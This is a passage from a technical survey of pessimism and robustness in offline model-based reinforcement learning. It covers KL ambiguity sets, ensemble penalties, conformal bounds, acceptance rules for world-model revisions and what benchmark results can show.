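max(1, ρe^ρH, ρ²/(pH))

The last term shows that transitions make learning harder for any method once they are rare enough, but how rare is less clear. At p = 0.001 in the example, the upper bound is 60 times the lower bound. The smallest transition probability accounts for nearly all of the upper bound but does not affect the lower bound.

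Once the radius reaches ln(1/p), the KL set includes distributions that put all the probability on a single next state, as long as that state has positive probability in the reference distribution. The robust planner therefore assumes that the worst possible next state always occurs. Wang and colleagues show that the agent then needs only about SA/p samples, whatever the desired accuracy, because it has to learn which next states are possible, not how probable they are. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, 299 samples are enough to see it at least once with 95% probability. The agent can rely on this smaller sample only if it knows that its radius is above the threshold, which depends on the unknown p. The planner also treats a route that fails once in a hundred trips the same as one that fails every other trip.

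For average rewards, Lu, Chen and Si need a number of samples proportional to SA/p² and to the square of how much the starting state can matter. The same bound covers KL, total variation and Wasserstein sets. They also list a result from other work, for total variation, that doesn't depend on p but makes a stronger assumption about how the states connect. At least for total variation, then, the dependence on rare transitions may come from the proof that covers all three kinds of set.

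## What tests with neural world models show

A neural world model does not store counts from which an agent could calculate a radius, so researchers use substitutes, such as the disagreement among the models in an ensemble, and test them by experiment. The agent usually trains its model and policy on a fixed dataset. The researchers then run the policy in the true environment, which is a simulator in most tests.

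Model errors can also do serious harm outside simulators. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. This was a wrong prediction but not necessarily model exploitation, since it could have misled a planner that compared only two plans. An experiment has to separate prediction error from model exploitation to show that pessimism is the right remedy.

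### From ensemble penalties to worst-case ensembles

Two systems from 2020 established the usual approach. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty about the next state. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, treats an action as unknown if the networks disagree too much about its result. Unknown actions lead to an absorbing state with a very low reward, whereas in R-max they lead to a fictitious state with the highest reward. In 2022, Marc Rigter and colleagues introduced RAMBO, which trains the model to fit the recorded data while also lowering the value of the current policy. Optimistic World Models instead trains the model to favour good outcomes. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation* (2026) develops RAMBO's idea into a game in which the model keeps adapting to the policy.

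*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ensemble as an ambiguity set. For each imagined action, the planner uses the network whose prediction has the lowest value. Where data are plentiful, the networks make similar predictions, so the worst case is close to the ordinary estimate.

The policy changes gradually. Each update multiplies an action's probability by e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's worst-case value and α controls the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If Q is 0.55 for route A and 0.50 for route B, and α is 0.1, a policy that starts at even odds takes A with probability 0.62 after one update and 0.99 after ten. Lin and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, these updates never lower the policy's worst-case value and converge to the best robust policy.

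The protection depends on how much the networks differ. If they all fit the record of the two routes exactly, they all give B a rate of 0.75, and the robust planner takes B. If five networks each learn from a random resample of the trips, at least one gives B a rate of 0.50 or less about 78% of the time, and the planner then usually takes A, so its choice depends partly on chance. Choosing the worst network separately at every step also combines errors that no single network makes together, as in a rectangular set.

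The method's average scores on twelve D4RL datasets are below, next to those of MOReL, RAMBO and PMDB, another pessimistic method. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour.

| Datasets | MOReL | RAMBO | PMDB | Robust regularized policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (6) | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Hopper (6) | 80.7 | 75.9 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

The new method clearly improves on MOReL and RAMBO, but it beats PMDB on only six of the twelve datasets. Pessimism doesn't always prevent failure on narrow data. On the HalfCheetah dataset produced by an expert policy, MOReL scored 8.4, while CQL, a conservative method without a world model, scored 97.3.

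### Keeping the worst case plausible

An adversary that searches a model for the worst next state can also exploit the model's errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose steering input randomly flips between left and right. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe because reversing a steering input of zero changes nothing. But a badly built ambiguity set may include a latent state in which the car turns anyway, causing the planner to reject this safe plan.

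One method uses a set of predictions within a KL radius of the model's prediction, and a detector that removes latent states that look unlike the training data. It determines the set's size by conformal prediction, which picks a threshold so that the set includes a chosen share of held-out cases. With 100 held-out cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. The guarantee applies to new cases of the same kind as the held-out ones, so a planner that seeks out unusual transitions can weaken it.

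On a real robot arm, a safety filter based on this worst case reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Using the worst case to choose among a trained policy's proposed actions raised the success rate from 35% to 70%. These gains don't show how well the method handles estimation error, because Seo and Bajcsy mainly want to protect the robot from conditions it can't observe, such as the amount of oil on a spatula. More data of the same kind would not remove that uncertainty.

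In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a video model and penalized hallucinations. A separate network gave each generated clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and they multiplied the reward by 1 − αH. To train this network, they compared generated clips with real recordings of the same actions on appearance, depth, motion and image quality.

On three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, training in the model with this penalty raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%. The best competing method reached 60.9% without it, so most of the gain did not require the penalty. That method was a reduced version of one that normally keeps updating its world model. On a real robot, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the original policy in 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

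### New data, reweighting and more search

An alternative to making the planner more cautious is to improve the model. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, compare several ways to do this, using a model that generates a video of each action's outcome. They set the share of recorded clips that depart from a default action to 25%, 5% or 0.5%. They scale regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

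They warn that more search makes over-optimism about rarely recorded actions more likely, but they measure regret rather than how much the model overestimates those actions. In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 reduced the plain model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30 when 5% of the clips departed from the default. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed at about 0.75 even when the planner scored more candidates.

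Reweighting makes rarely recorded actions count for more in training. In the same task, it lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17 at the 5% level, and to 0.14 when training then concentrated on the actions the planner takes. At the 0.5% level, regret stayed at about 0.72 with or without reweighting, because the record contained too few examples to reweight.

New data helped far more at that level. Adding 300 new clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to about 0.30. The same number of clips from the original policy reduced it to 0.38, as did clips chosen where the model was most uncertain. Clips of the action that the model ranked best reduced it to 0.34. An agent that acts on its model's recommendations would collect this last kind of data, so its mistakes help to correct the model, though less efficiently than seeking out the missing actions.

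Kim and colleagues propose CURE, a method that chooses among these remedies. The table gives the average regret of CURE and two forms of pessimism over four sets of tasks.

| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Plain model, with 300 new clips at the 0.5% level | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Mean value minus a multiple of its spread | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
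| Lower bound from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

The pessimistic rules also used the 300 new clips, so the fair comparison is with the second row. Subtracting a multiple of the spread did slightly worse than the plain model at every level. The lower bound from ten models did about as well or slightly better, but averaging ten models might have helped even without pessimism. The plain planner already favours actions common in the record, so the comparison shows only that further pessimism added little.

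CURE uses a certificate to decide when to trust the planner. The certificate is the planner's predicted advantage over a fixed action, minus the model's error multiplied by a measure of mismatch. The error is the root-mean-square error in predicted values over the record, after removing any part common to all actions. The mismatch grows when either the planner's choice or the fixed action is rare in the record.

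The mismatch between always taking route B and always taking route A is 5.2, so B's predicted advantage of 0.15 passes only if the error is below 0.029. If each route had 52 trips, the mismatch would be 2 and an error of up to 0.075 would be acceptable. The mismatch depends only on proportions, so 4,000 trips out of 104,000 would give the same 5.2 as 4 out of 104. The number of trips affects only the estimate of the error, which is unreliable when few held-out clips show the rare action.

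In the block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Image quality was a poor substitute. The 22% of decisions with the best scores on a standard image-quality measure had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others. At the 0.5% level, however, only 4% of decisions passed the certificate, so an agent that could not collect more data would rarely have a decision it could trust.

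Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing a model without new recordings. Someone compares two trajectories generated by the model and chooses the more realistic one, and training makes that trajectory more probable. The choice must be based on realism because a trajectory that passes through a wall may reach the goal sooner. In mazes of 100 cells, 1,600 labels focused on uncertain transitions raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, while labels spread evenly raised it to 93.2%. However, the labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, and the researchers didn't test whether policies improved. Training a model from scratch took about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that from a thousand recorded transitions, so real data are much more efficient where the agent can get them.

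### Finding the cause of a failure

A poor result alone doesn't show whether better data or a better planner would help. Zhu and colleagues split the loss into the part that would remain if the same planner used the true environment as its model and the additional loss from using the learned model. The additional loss can be negative if a model error happens to compensate for a weakness in the planner.

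Suppose a planner considers only routes A and B, always takes A, and succeeds on 60% of trips. A back road that it never considers succeeds 90% of the time, so the loss is 30 percentage points. If B also succeeds 90% of the time, a correct model would have led the planner to B, and the whole loss comes from the model's error. If B succeeds 60% of the time, a correct model would not have helped, and the whole loss comes from ignoring the back road. Trips on A look the same in both cases, so no matter how many are recorded, any estimate of the loss from ignoring the back road must be wrong by at least 15 percentage points on average in one of the two cases.

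Trips on B would show the cause of the failure. In a test with 400 pairs of small simulated environments that differed only in the effect of an action the agent had not tried, attributing the failure without new evidence was right about half the time. After enough trials of that action, the attribution was always right. Improving the planner after every failure can therefore waste effort, and so can collecting more data about actions the agent already takes.

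### Accepting a change only if its gain exceeds the error

The acceptance rule that Zhu and colleagues propose compares a new plan with a reference plan. Let S be the estimated advantage of the new plan in the model, B a bound on the model's error about that advantage, and ξ a bound on the error from using a limited number of imagined rollouts. The agent accepts the new plan only if

S − B − ξ > 0

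If S exceeds ξ by at most B, the plan is promising and the agent tests the model further. If S doesn't exceed ξ, the agent puts the plan aside.

With one-sided margins at 90% confidence, the agent would need 205 trips on each route to confirm B's estimated advantage of 0.15 over A. Halving the advantage to 0.075 would roughly quadruple that number, to 819, because the number of trips needed is inversely proportional to the square of the advantage.

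In small simulated environments, accepting every plan with a positive predicted advantage caused harm in 5.1% of 11,520 decisions. The rule reduced this to 0.3%, but its strictest version can reject every plan when there is little data.

Zhu and colleagues, whose paper is still under review, also tested a version for language models that call software tools. The language model first proposes a call. A world model called Qwen-AgentWorld then proposes a revision and predicts its consequences, and the rule decides whether to accept it. These are the success rates with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on three benchmarks:

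| Rule for revisions | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Always accept | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 50.8% |
| Pessimistic gate | 41.6% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| Proposed rule | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 91.6% |

Always trusting the world model badly hurt performance on BFCL v4 and helped slightly elsewhere. The pessimistic gate did better than this in every test, but on BFCL v4 the language model would still have done much better without the world model.

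The proposed rule is also pessimistic because it subtracts two error bounds, but it subtracts them from the difference between two actions, where any error common to both cancels out. Using only the estimated advantage already gave an average of 84.6%. Adding the bound on rollout error raised this to 87.3%, and then adding the bound on model error raised it to 91.6%.

The researchers set the bound on model error using a fifth of the requests, for which they had the correct answers. The rival rules didn't use those answers. This advantage can't explain the whole lead over the pessimistic gate, because the version without the bound was also well ahead.

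The theoretical guarantee only limits the share of *all* requests for which the agent accepts a harmful change. If that limit is 5% and the agent accepts changes for 10% of requests, half of the accepted changes could be harmful. Accepted changes also have the highest estimated advantages, where the optimizer's curse makes overestimates most likely.

### Failures that have other causes

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anya Sims and colleagues (2024) found that existing offline planners failed even when given the true dynamics instead of a learned model.

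They trace the failure to short rollouts. If every rollout starts in a recorded state and lasts five steps, the agent may reach some states only on the last step. It uses the value function's estimate for such a state to evaluate earlier actions, but it never tries an action there, so nothing corrects the estimate. If the estimate is 0.9 and the true value is 0.2, the agent learns to head for that state. MOPO's penalty can't prevent this, because it measures uncertainty about the next state, which is zero for a perfect model. The remedy is pessimism about the value function or, as in the Bayesian method of Ni and colleagues, rollouts long enough to make the value function matter less.

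In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested whether planners that follow the gradient of a model's predictions exploit the model's errors more than planners that sample action sequences. A simulated robot had to reach goals, and the episode ended if it touched a hazard. Before every step, the sampling planners considered at least 65,536 action sequences in each of six rounds. A hybrid planner sampled fewer sequences, then improved the resulting plan by following the gradient.

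Every planner overestimated its future return, on average by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. For comparison, the hybrid planner's average return for a whole episode on the easier task was 1.3 when planning 10 steps ahead. The hybrid's overestimates were not measurably larger than those of the sampling planners. A purely gradient-based planner overestimated the most at 20 and 30 steps but the least at 10.

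Younger finds no evidence that the hybrid exploits the model more than sampling does. Some or all of the planners may still have exploited it, because they all searched for high predicted returns, which left no baseline for comparison. The value function was also deliberately optimistic, since its training penalized underestimates more than overestimates. The measurement left out episodes that failed early, because it used only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode. About two thirds of failures happened in the first 300 steps.

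The failures are better evidence that exploitation was not the main problem. With a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, between 93% and 98% of each planner's failures came soon after a plan that the model had predicted would break the safety constraint. The robot usually failed because the planner found no safe plan and had no fallback, and only rarely because the model wrongly predicted that a plan was safe.

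Increasing the safety margin helped only up to a point. On the harder task, the hybrid's failure rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with a margin of 0.1 metres. At 0.5 metres, the failure rate rose to 43% because the planner often found no nearby plan that met the constraint.

### What benchmark scores can settle

The D4RL scores measure average performance in the same simulator that produced the data, so they test estimation error and coverage but not changes in conditions. Averages are also weak evidence about worst-case guarantees. Even 40 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.2% at 95% confidence, so real-robot tests of this size can't confirm that failures are rare.

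Tuning makes small leads less convincing. In the HaWMPO tests, Chen and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each group of tasks by comparing success rates in the benchmark. The optimizer's curse also applies to this choice. If three settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score overstates the true success rate by 1.7 points on average. The method's lead over the best rival was 2.8 points. The paper also gives two success rates for its method on one group of tasks, 61.6% and 66.2%, and the rival's 64.0% lies between them.

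High scores can also reflect how well a method fits a particular benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 91.6% with the rule that Zhu and colleagues propose, while OpenAI's far more capable GPT-6 Astra averaged 84.6% without the world model. Selective revisions can therefore help a great deal with these tool calls, but the scores don't measure how well either system would plan in an unfamiliar environment.

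Scores can still refute general claims, as Ni and colleagues' scores did for the claim that offline agents always need built-in conservatism. To test whether pessimism fixes model exploitation, researchers would need to vary only the penalty and keep the data, the model and the amount of search fixed. They would also need to compare each plan's predicted return with its actual return, including in episodes that fail early. If a stronger penalty raised the score without narrowing the gap between the two returns, its benefit would have to come from something other than correcting overestimates.
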